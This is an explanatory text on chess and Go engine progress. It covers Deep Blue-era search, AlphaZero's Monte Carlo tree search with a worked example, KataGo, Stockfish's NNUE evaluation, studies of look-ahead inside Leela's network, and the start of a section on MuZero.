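Programs since 1997 have not needed more speed than Deep Blue to surpass it, so speed was not the main cause of strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a good desktop processor from around 2021 ran Stockfish at 78 million positions per second, well under half of Deep Blue's speed. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern program running on a 1994 personal computer would have reached Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

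Special hardware had also lost much of its advantage. The best machines from Belle to Deep Blue carried out basic chess operations in dedicated circuits. Once ordinary processors could handle 64-bit numbers, a program could store the locations of each kind of piece in one number, with one bit per square, and update a rook's possible moves in as little as two machine cycles.

Ratings show how much chess programs later improved, but not why. *PAWN* (2026), a paper on using neural networks to value chess pieces, gives the original Stockfish an estimated rating of 2747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692. With that gap, the older version would score less than half a point in 100 games. Separating the effects of hardware and software requires matches between old and new programs on the same machine.

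The LessWrong post describes two such experiments. In the first, Rebel 6.0, from a family of programs that was among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s, lost all 1,000 games it played against a recent Stockfish on a modern computer. That result shows only that the gap is very large, so the second experiment gave Stockfish 3, from 2013, more time against Stockfish 13, from 2021, until the two were level. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation. Over the same eight years, computers with processors costing under $1,000 became about eight times faster.

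A factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of eight is three, so by this measure software contributed about 60 percent of the progress. The post's estimate, based on ratings, is 50 to 70 percent. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the balance might be different in longer games. Some of the software gain came from better evaluation, since Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions in 2020.

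The Stockfish team reports that version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two releases were a little over three years apart. The team's announcement gives no details of the test, but the figure is in line with the 32-fold gain over the eight years before 2021.

Older estimates of software's share are somewhat smaller. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, which would make software responsible for a third to a half of all progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes its estimates for chess as very noisy but consistent with software accounting for about half.

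None of these figures completely separates the two causes. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two experiments to separate them. One would measure absolute improvement by comparing the engines on the task for which the old one was optimized. The other would measure that improvement combined with adaptation to new hardware. A match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 on a modern machine probably measures some of both. Better software also depends on computing power during development. The Stockfish project asks volunteers to lend their computers for testing, and Regan notes that programmers now set the weights of evaluation functions by massive empirical testing. This reliance on testing supports Sutton, since the programmers are replacing human judgement with computation.

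### What "brute force" can fairly mean

Brute force in chess can mean full-width search to a fixed depth, but not a search of the whole game, which no program has come close to completing. Full-width, fixed-depth search describes the basic design of the champions of the late 1970s and 1980s fairly well, and the foundation of Deep Blue's search, but not Stockfish, which prunes far more than it can prove safe.

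Shannon used "brute force" more loosely, to mean a huge amount of simple calculation where a master would use judgement. He complained that even his selective type B program would rely too much on "brute force" calculations and too little on logical analysis of the position, like a beginner with tremendous energy and accuracy but no experience. Deep Blue partly relies on brute force in this sense, despite its chess knowledge, and so does Stockfish, which examines tens of millions of positions per second on a desktop computer.

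Simon and Newell were right that strong play would require selective search guided by fallible rules, but they misjudged how programs would select moves well, as well as the date of the computer's victory. Programs that picked out a few moves in advance, as their own did in 1958, lost to programs that did not. Stockfish selects moves largely through quick test searches, and its later rounds of search can correct many of the mistakes.

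Null-move pruning needs a fast computer. When seven or fewer plies remain, Stockfish's null-move test has no full plies left to search and becomes a quiescence search. A program that could look only six plies ahead would get little from such a test, so its programmers would have good reason to search every move instead.

Once a machine is fast enough for selective search to work well, each gain in speed also adds more depth. A tenfold gain deepens an exact alpha-beta search by little more than one ply. In Stockfish 17's search from the starting position, work grew 24 percent per ply, and at that rate the same gain would add about eleven nominal plies.

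## AlphaZero: tree search guided by a neural network

Stockfish's selective search depends on speed, but AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in late 2017, beat Stockfish while examining about a thousand times fewer positions per second. AlphaZero's guesses come from a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training until its outputs fit the training examples. Given a position, one part of the network, the policy network, assigns each legal move a probability. The other part, the value network, estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

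AlphaZero uses both of the network's outputs in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree one position at a time, guided by running averages of estimated results. Earlier Go programs also used MCTS, but they judged a new position by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end. AlphaGo combined such games with a value network. AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of AlphaZero, dropped the random games and judged new positions with the network alone (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

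### One visit, step by step

The root of the tree is the position on the board. For every legal move a in every position s that the tree contains, the program stores four numbers:

- N(s,a), the number of visits that have passed through the move, where a visit is one pass through the tree;
- W(s,a), the sum of the values that those visits returned;
- Q(s,a) = W(s,a) / N(s,a), their average, seen from the side of the player who makes the move;
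- P(s,a), the move's prior, which is the probability that the policy network gave it.

Each visit begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the move

argmax over a of Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

and repeats this at each position it reaches. "Argmax over a" means the move for which the expression is largest. ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves in position s, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The first term, Q, favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move collects visits of its own and grows slowly as visits go to other moves.

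When the selected move leads to a position outside the tree, the program expands the tree by adding that position. The network evaluates the new position once. Its move probabilities become the priors for the moves from that position, and N, W and Q start at zero for each move. Its value estimate v is used in the last step, backup. If the game has ended, the program uses the real result instead of v.

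In the backup step, the program follows the path back to the root, adding 1 to N and v to W for each move and recalculating Q. It changes the sign of v at every ply, because a position worth +0.4 to White is worth −0.4 to Black. When the visits or the time run out, the program plays the root move with the most visits.

### A worked example

Suppose the player to move has three moves, A, B and C, to which the policy network gives priors of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and c is 1.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the first visit to A returns +0.2 and every later one returns −0.2, because the search finds a strong reply. Visits to B always return +0.3, and visits to C would return +0.6, which makes C the best move. Before the first visit, ΣN is zero and every bonus would be zero, so the example sets ΣN to 1 for that visit.

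| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move selected | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.08 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.08 | A | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.11 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.13 | B | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.15 | B | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.17 | A | −0.2 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.18 | B | +0.3 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.20 | B | +0.3 |
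| 9 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.21 | A | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.23 | B | +0.3 |

At visit 5, for instance, two of the four previous visits have gone to B, so B's score is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.35 × √4 / (1 + 2) = 0.65. The search starts with A because of its high prior, switches to B once A's value proves low, and returns to A occasionally as A's bonus grows back. After 32 visits, A has had 8, B 24 and C none.

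On visit 33 the score of C reaches 0.424, just above 0.419 for B and 0.416 for A. That visit returns a value of +0.6, and C then receives every visit through the 57th, when it overtakes B by 25 visits to 24. A program limited to 40 visits would still have played B, because C would have had only eight visits to B's 24.

If C's prior were 0.005 instead of 0.05, its score before its first visit would be 1.5 × 0.005 × √ΣN, which doesn't exceed B's average of 0.3 until ΣN passes 1,600. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training, so a search of that size would never visit C, the best move. Unlike the selective programs of the 1970s, the search never permanently discards a move, but a very low prior has the same effect when the number of visits is fixed.

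Programs differ in the starting value Q they give unvisited moves. Starting at zero makes these moves look bad in a winning position, where every visited move averages well above zero, and attractive in a losing one. KataGo, an open-source Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), instead starts from the average value of the parent position and subtracts 0.2 times the square root of the prior probability the search has already explored. If the parent averages 0.7 and the visited moves hold 81 percent of the prior probability, an unvisited move starts at 0.7 − 0.2 × √0.81 = 0.52.

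### Averages instead of minimax

Alpha-beta search gives a position the value of its best continuation, while MCTS gives it the average value over all its visits. As the visits concentrate on the strongest replies, the average moves towards the minimax value, though it still includes the early visits to bad replies.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues argued that averaging suits a neural network because its estimates can contain odd errors. Minimax picks out extreme scores, so the largest errors tend to reach the root, whereas an average lets errors cancel. If ten moves are all worth exactly 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.15 on average, while the mean of all ten will typically be within about 0.03 of 0.

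This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact, and averaging also makes the search slow to lower its estimate of a bad move. If a move has averaged +0.3 over 100 visits and the search then finds a forced loss, the average takes another 30 visits to fall to zero, even if every one of them returns −1. A single oversight can lose a chess game, and before AlphaZero, chess programs with traditional MCTS were much weaker than alpha-beta programs.

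### How search and network train each other

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from games they played against themselves, called self-play. Training starts with random network weights, so the first games are random too. At each turn, the program runs MCTS and records the share of visits that each root move received. At the end of the game, it labels each recorded position with the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss by the player to move in that position.

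Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's value estimate, p(a) its probability for move a and π(a) the share of visits that a received. The first term is small when the value network predicts the result well, and the second when the policy network's probabilities match the visits. The third keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ from growing too large, with its own constant c.

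In the worked example, the shares after 57 visits are 14 percent for A, 42 for B and 44 for C, while the priors were 60, 35 and 5. Training pushes the priors towards these shares. The next time a similar position comes up, C starts with a higher prior, so the search reaches it sooner and can use the saved visits to look further ahead. The policy network learns to imitate a search that is usually stronger than the network alone, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Silver and Schrittwieser's team describe this as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it.

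A move that the search never visits gets a share of zero, so the network learns to give it an even lower prior. To counter this, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the root during self-play, with a weight of 25 percent. If the noise gives 0.1 to the move with a prior of 0.005, its prior rises to 0.75 × 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.1 ≈ 0.029, and the search reaches it well within 100 visits. The program also picks some of its moves in proportion to their visits, so the games vary.

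### What the selection rule approximates

The designers of AlphaGo worked out the selection rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, later proved that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The problem is to divide the visits among the moves so that the average Q is as high as possible, minus a penalty for departing from the priors. The weight of the penalty is

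λ = c · √ΣN / (number of moves + ΣN)

With three moves and c = 1.5, λ is 0.24 after 32 visits and 0.05 after 800, so the priors matter less relative to the search results as visits accumulate. Grill and colleagues showed that each visit goes to the move whose extra visit would raise this objective fastest. If the ideal division stayed fixed during the search, each move's actual share of visits would differ from its ideal share by at most (number of moves − 1) / (number of moves + ΣN).

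The ideal division gives every move with a positive prior some share, but visits come in whole numbers. With a prior of 0.005, move C's ideal share is about 0.0008, which is less than one visit in 800. Grill and colleagues therefore proposed using the exact solution instead of the visit counts. This beat the original method on Atari games and continuous control tasks, and it performed consistently with few visits. The proof does not establish that Q is correct, so a search can follow the rule perfectly and still play a losing move.

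### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in about three days from 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 search visits per move. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, under the time limits of that earlier match. It used four TPUs (Google's specialized chips for neural networks), while its opponent used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same algorithm but began its training on human games.

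Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

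AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess, in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. It learned chess from 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 TPUs to generate them. The 2017 preprint reported matches of 100 games, played at one minute per move on a single machine with four TPUs:

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses | Positions per second (AlphaZero) | Positions per second (opponent) |
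|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 80,000 | 70 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 40,000 | 35 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60 | – | 40 | – | – |

The 2017 preprint calls AlphaZero's search arguably more "human-like" and closer to Shannon's selective proposal. That is fair compared with Stockfish but less so compared with people, because AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions in one minute, while de Groot's grandmasters looked at about 100 branches or fewer. Counting positions also understates AlphaZero's computation relative to Stockfish's. AlphaZero moved much of the computation from searching to evaluating, and running its large network on one position takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's evaluation did.

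### The objections to the first match

Chess players and programmers soon questioned the Stockfish match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a comment that Doggers published in *AlphaZero Chess*. He objected that Stockfish normally spends extra time on critical positions, which the fixed minute per move prevented. He added that the version was a year old, that it ran on more parallel search threads than its developers had properly tested, and that its 1 GB transposition table was much too small for that many threads. Romstad expected far more draws under normal conditions.

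He also objected to the claim that AlphaZero had surpassed Stockfish after four hours of learning. The training used 5,000 chips, so four hours amounted to about 2.3 years of computation on one chip. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had used a supercomputer while Stockfish had run on the equivalent of his laptop. This was wrong about the match, in which AlphaZero ran on one machine and Stockfish on 64 threads, but it would have been a reasonable description of the training.

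*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports a rerun of the match under conditions much closer to those of a normal computer championship. Stockfish now had access to tablebases, which are databases with the exact result of every position with few pieces left (ChessBase, *Full AlphaZero paper is published*, 2018).

| | 2017 | 2018 |
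|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time per player | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's transposition table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero and Stockfish | 80,000 and 70 million | 60,000 and 60 million |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |

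AlphaZero still won clearly, so the poor conditions in 2017 do not explain its victory. But Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 percent of games. AlphaZero's score fell from 64 to 57.5 percent, which by the Elo formula reduces its lead from about 100 points to about 52. ChessBase overlooked this difference when it described the result as roughly unchanged. Part of the drop may come from the longer thinking time, since stronger play on both sides tends to produce more draws.

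The 2018 paper also answered the complaint that AlphaZero had played an old version of Stockfish. AlphaZero won further matches against the newest development version, from January 2018, and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, while examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. In shogi it beat Elmo in 91.2 percent of games, and with a hundredth of Elmo's time it still won 46 percent.

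In Go, AlphaZero won 61 percent of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps, but DeepMind had trained its strongest AlphaGo Zero more than four times as long. The match therefore showed that the general method could equal the specialized one with the same amount of training, but not that AlphaZero was the strongest Go program.

Nobody could fully settle what counted as equal hardware, because Stockfish could not use TPUs or graphics processors and AlphaZero's network would have run slowly on ordinary processors. The 2018 paper compares one of its TPUs to a Titan V graphics card, whose performance ChessBase put close to that of a card costing $1,200. Four such cards would make a powerful machine, but an enthusiast could buy them.

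DeepMind released pseudocode and 210 of the 1,000 games, so other researchers could inspect some of the games but could not rerun the match. They could only rebuild the method, and the cost of training was a serious obstacle to that.

### KataGo

KataGo is AlphaZero's most important open successor in Go. Its developer, Wu, released the code and the trained networks. KataGo kept AlphaZero's basic loop and still started from random play without human games, but it learned far more from each unit of computation. Its main run took 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's earlier reconstruction of AlphaZero, which had needed about 74 GPU-years on the same type of GPU.

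Some of the saving came from varying the amount of search between turns. The value network learns from only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, while the policy network needs deep searches whose results differ from its initial prediction. Wu therefore ran a full search on a random quarter of the turns, initially with 600 positions, and a fast search with 100 on the rest, and used only the full searches as training examples. This averages 225 positions per turn instead of 600, which yields about 2.7 times as many games for the same computation, while the number of examples for the policy network falls by only a third.

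Wu also noticed that even when random noise led the search to a good move, a poor first evaluation could stop the search from visiting it again. During training, KataGo therefore guarantees each root move that has received a visit at least √(2 · P · ΣN) visits. With a prior P of 0.05 and 800 total visits ΣN, this comes to about nine. Most of these moves are bad, so the program removes the extra visits from the training data unless the search found the move to be good. Otherwise the network would learn to recommend bad moves because the search had been forced to visit them.

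The extra prediction targets also made a noticeable difference. AlphaZero's value network is trained only on who won, even if the loser misjudged just one corner of the board. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point at the end, so training can trace the error to that corner. It also predicts the opponent's next reply. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the reply and ownership predictions are used only to speed up training, not to choose moves.

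Wu also changed the network. A convolutional network like AlphaZero's processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so distant areas affect each other only after many layers. KataGo adds layers that summarize the whole board and feed the summary back into each local calculation. This helps with ko fights, in which a player who wants to recapture a stone must first make a threat elsewhere, because the rules forbid repeating a position.

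Unlike AlphaZero, KataGo also receives some hand-chosen information about Go as input, which Wu found significantly improved learning. This qualifies Sutton's argument that general methods win in the long run, but KataGo's later progress supports it. Its newer networks trained for over 15,000 processor-days, about 29 times as many as the original run, and became much stronger. By 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, which is why researchers chose to attack it.

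Training a chess program also takes much less computation now. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program from random play in 2.5 days on eight graphics processors. With 100,000 visits per move, it scored 53 percent over 100 games against Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions per move. That limit was only twice the program's visit count, whereas Stockfish 8 searched about a thousand times as many positions as AlphaZero. Braun's network is small, but by version 13 Stockfish also evaluated positions with a neural network.

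## Learned evaluation, and how strong it is without search

Until 2020, Stockfish's evaluation function was a formula like Shannon's, but longer and better tuned, built from chess concepts that experts had chosen. On 6 August 2020 the project added a neural network that works from little more than the locations of the pieces, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. NNUE stands, in reverse order, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu introduced the design in 2018 for computer shogi.

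### A network for ordinary processors

NNUE encodes the board twice, once in relation to each king. Each input combines that king's square, a kind of piece and a square where such a piece might stand, for example "White king on g1, black knight on f4", and equals 1 if the description is true and 0 if not. The version in Stockfish 14 has 64 × 11 × 64 = 45,056 inputs per king, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. The 11 kinds of piece are the five non-king pieces of each colour and one kind that both kings share. At most 32 inputs per king can equal 1 at once, because the board holds at most 32 pieces.

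Each input has its own list of weights, which had 256 numbers in the 2020 network. For each king, the first layer adds up the lists of all the true inputs, and the engine stores the two sums in an accumulator. If a knight moves from f4 to d5, one input per king becomes false and another becomes true. The engine subtracts one list from each sum and adds another, which takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. Adding up the lists from scratch for 30 pieces would take 15,360. A capture means subtracting one more list from each sum. A king move changes every input for that king, so the engine has to recompute that king's sum from scratch.

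The rest of the 2020 network is tiny, requiring about 17,400 multiplications per position, calculated from the layer sizes on the reference page *Stockfish NNUE*. The network's numbers are 8-bit or 16-bit integers, and ordinary processors have instructions that handle many of these at once. With 256-bit instructions, a processor can add a whole list of 256 weights in 16 steps. A graphics processor would help little, because it works best on large batches of positions, while alpha-beta search needs each score to choose the next position to evaluate.

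The network still took more time than the handwritten function. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined a little over 50 million positions per second, half the previous speed. Better evaluation more than made up for the slower search. The Stockfish project reported that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost in a match against Stockfish 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed.

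### Learning from search results

The first networks learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had scored with a search of moderate depth. They learned to estimate in one step what the search had found by examining many positions. The earlier version of Stockfish that produced the scores used a handwritten evaluation, so human chess knowledge remained in the training data even where the network replaced the handwritten code.

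Later versions of Stockfish relied more on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reimplements AlphaZero's method for chess. Stockfish 16.1 (2024) removed the handwritten evaluation function and added a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide. Stockfish 19 (2026) dropped this second network, which had done badly in some positions. Its developers trained the main network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. They report a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, but the release changed several things at once, so the share due to Leela's scores is unknown.

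Leela's network is far larger than Stockfish's. It is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and at each layer it can use information from all 64 squares to update what it has computed for each one. The largest network that Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained for Leela in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* has 243 million adjustable numbers and needs 12.8 billion arithmetic operations per position. That is several hundred thousand times as many operations as Stockfish's 2020 network needed, although Stockfish's networks have grown since. Like AlphaZero, Leela can therefore evaluate only a small fraction of the positions that Stockfish does.

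The two designs have ended up fairly close in strength. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer transformer design added over 100 Elo points to Leela and led to tournament victories over Stockfish. A general rating list from April 2026, cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), still puts Stockfish ahead, at 3652 to Leela's 3444, which gives Stockfish an expected score of 77 percent. Such comparisons depend heavily on hardware, as they did for AlphaZero.

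### Taking the search away

A program with a policy network can play without search by choosing the move with the highest probability. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's strongest network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played this way and 5,185 with search, according to the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That rate is too small to measure directly, and is inferred from ratings based on games against opponents of intermediate strength. The network alone was about as strong as the first AlphaGo, rated 3,144, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimated that KataGo's policy network alone plays at the level of a top-100 European player.

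The most thorough comparison for chess comes from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the winning chances after each legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates took about 24 years of computing time. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The program scores every legal move once and plays the best, without examining any replies. Stockfish did the searching in advance, so the network needs little computation for each move.

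Ruoss and his team ran a tournament between their network, Stockfish, and several versions of AlphaZero and Leela. A policy network alone plays its most probable move. A value network alone evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best one, which amounts to a one-ply search.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Search with 400 visits |
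|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The 270-million-parameter transformer reached an Elo rating of 2299, about the same as Leela's policy network. Stockfish reached 2711 with 50 milliseconds per legal move, the setting used to produce the training data, so the transformer has an expected score of about 9 percent against it. With a search of only 400 visits, Leela rated 566 points higher than its policy network alone and 440 points higher than its value network alone.

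### How strong is "grandmaster level"?

Ruoss and colleagues call their network's play grandmaster level because it reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz games (a few minutes per player) on the website Lichess. It was rated 2299 against other programs there. They suggest that the gap arises because people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two player pools may not be comparable, and because programs punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely.

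The network also had help finishing won games. It scores a forced win in three moves and one in five as equally good, so it could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all had winning chances above 99 percent, the program therefore played the one that Stockfish rated highest. This should matter only in games that were already almost won, but winning them is part of playing strength.

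Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, do not call any network of this kind "grandmaster". They point out that website ratings run well above ordinary tournament ratings, and that no one has tested these networks against people at slow time controls. Apart from the blitz games on Lichess, they found only a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Their caution seems right, since slow time controls give a human opponent more time to find the networks' tactical errors.

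Newer networks play slightly better with much less computation. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, using only its policy, was rated 2347 on the scale of Ruoss and colleagues and needed about a thirtieth of the arithmetic. Miłosz and colleagues then tried to improve a Leela network for play without search. Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, is trained to imitate a search, so it spreads probability over several moves worth examining, whereas a player without search needs only the best one. They trained the network further on games it played against itself without search, and added a penalty for abandoning moves to which the original network gave high probability.

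The share of puzzles solved rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, but playing strength hardly changed. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of playing strength. In 71 percent of the puzzles the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice. A search needs only a few visits to reach a second choice, which helps explain why 400 visits add so much.

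### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without a search program may still look ahead. A network with 15 layers carries out a long calculation, and training could have led some of those layers to work through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a Leela policy network, using about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

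The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square at each layer, so the researchers could check whether h4 mattered before any rook had moved there. They altered the best move by making a small change to the position, such as removing a piece. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the changed position into the network's calculation for the original one. Copying the numbers for the target square of White's second move at the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, which would take a move from 50 percent to 13. Apart from that square, the target of the first move and the square they had changed, the most influential square reduced the odds by a factor of only 1.7.

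They also found a component that passes information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. Blocking this connection reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than 10 percent of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than blocking the component's 4,095 other connections together. They then trained a simple classifier to predict White's next move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when they applied the same method to a network with random weights.

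The interventions are stronger evidence than the classifier because they show that the network uses this information to choose its move, but they don't show that it searches. Jenner and colleagues looked at one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternative lines. They also chose positions where look-ahead was likely, many of which involved sacrifices. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this behaviour varied greatly between positions.

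### When the network finds the move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the same network's policy would choose if the calculation stopped after each layer. Playing strength rose from 351 at the input to 1670 after the next-to-last layer and 2268 at the end. In many puzzles, however, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 such cases, almost half of them forced checkmates.

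The look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues was working in these puzzles too. The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers changed the network's internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 72 percent of the puzzles it had previously lost in this way, but it failed some that it had solved before. Playing cautiously is reasonable in ordinary positions, where most sacrifices are bad, but the network did so even where its look-ahead had found a win.

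In 97 percent of these puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose, so comparing the two positions, as a one-ply search does, would have avoided the error. The full engine also finds these moves if it has enough visits.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example from a newer Leela network. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the policy assigns this move 28.8 percent and a pawn capture on g7 35.8 percent. Any program that tries each legal move and applies the rules will find the checkmate. The network has learned a form of look-ahead, but it cannot check its conclusions against the rules, and it does the same amount of calculation for every position, however difficult.

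### Fortresses

Search also handles fortresses poorly. These are positions in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. In a simple example, White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on h2, and Black has only a king, on h8. The pawn must reach h8 to become a queen, but that square is dark, so the bishop can never drive the black king away from it. Black moves the king in and out of the corner, and if White takes away all its moves, the result is stalemate. The position is a draw, but Shannon's piece values put White four points ahead.

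Searching deeper doesn't help much, because White can keep the bishop and the pawn for as long as it likes. Every line that avoids stalemate still ends with White four points ahead. The fifty-move rule can take almost 600 plies to produce a draw, because White has five pawn moves that restart the count. A tablebase solves this example, since so few pieces remain, but fortresses also arise with many more pieces on the board.

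Monroe and Chalmers describe a tournament game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish and built a fortress. Stockfish evaluated the position at +7 in its own favour after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. A score of +3 normally corresponds to a winning chance of over 99 percent, but the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 percent and estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3 percent and of a loss at 21.5 percent. It reached this estimate from the position alone, without proving that the fortress would hold.

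In another game, Leela trapped a white rook behind a white pawn, and Stockfish's evaluation turned against White only several moves later, after it had searched hundreds of millions of positions. When Monroe and Chalmers removed that pawn to let the rook escape, the probability their network gave to the trapping move fell from 37 percent to less than 5, so the network was responding to the trap itself.

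Monroe and Chalmers helped develop Leela's networks and chose examples that favour those networks, so the two games do not show how often Stockfish makes such errors. Stockfish already had a neural evaluation in both games, so replacing the handwritten function did not remove the problem. Training on positions scored by Leela may have passed on some of its ability to recognise fortresses, but a small network that has to run millions of times per second has less capacity for it.

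## MuZero: searching in a learned model of the game

Stockfish, AlphaZero and KataGo can misjudge who is winning, but they always apply the rules correctly. When they try a move during a search, they update a copy of the board, so every position in the search tree could arise in a real game. DeepMind's MuZero, published as a preprint in 2019 and in *Nature* in 2020, instead uses a neural network to predict the consequences of each move, so both the positions and the evaluations in its search are approximate.

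AlphaZero's tree search needs the rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves there, and recognize when the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces all three uses of the rules with learned predictions. MuZero still plays real games, which supply the legal moves in the current position and the final result. Inside the search, however, it can try illegal moves or play on after checkmate.

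A chess program can apply the exact rules with very little computation, so it gains little by replacing them with a learned model. But few problems outside board games have a perfect simulator, and Schrittwieser and colleagues had in mind areas such as robotics and industrial control.

### Three learned functions

MuZero consists of three functions, all of them neural networks that train together:

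- The representation function h converts the current position and some of its history into a hidden state s₀, which is a block of numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a move, and returns the next hidden state and any points scored on the way: (r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, a₁).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value: (p, v) = f(s). It does the work of AlphaZero's policy and value networks.

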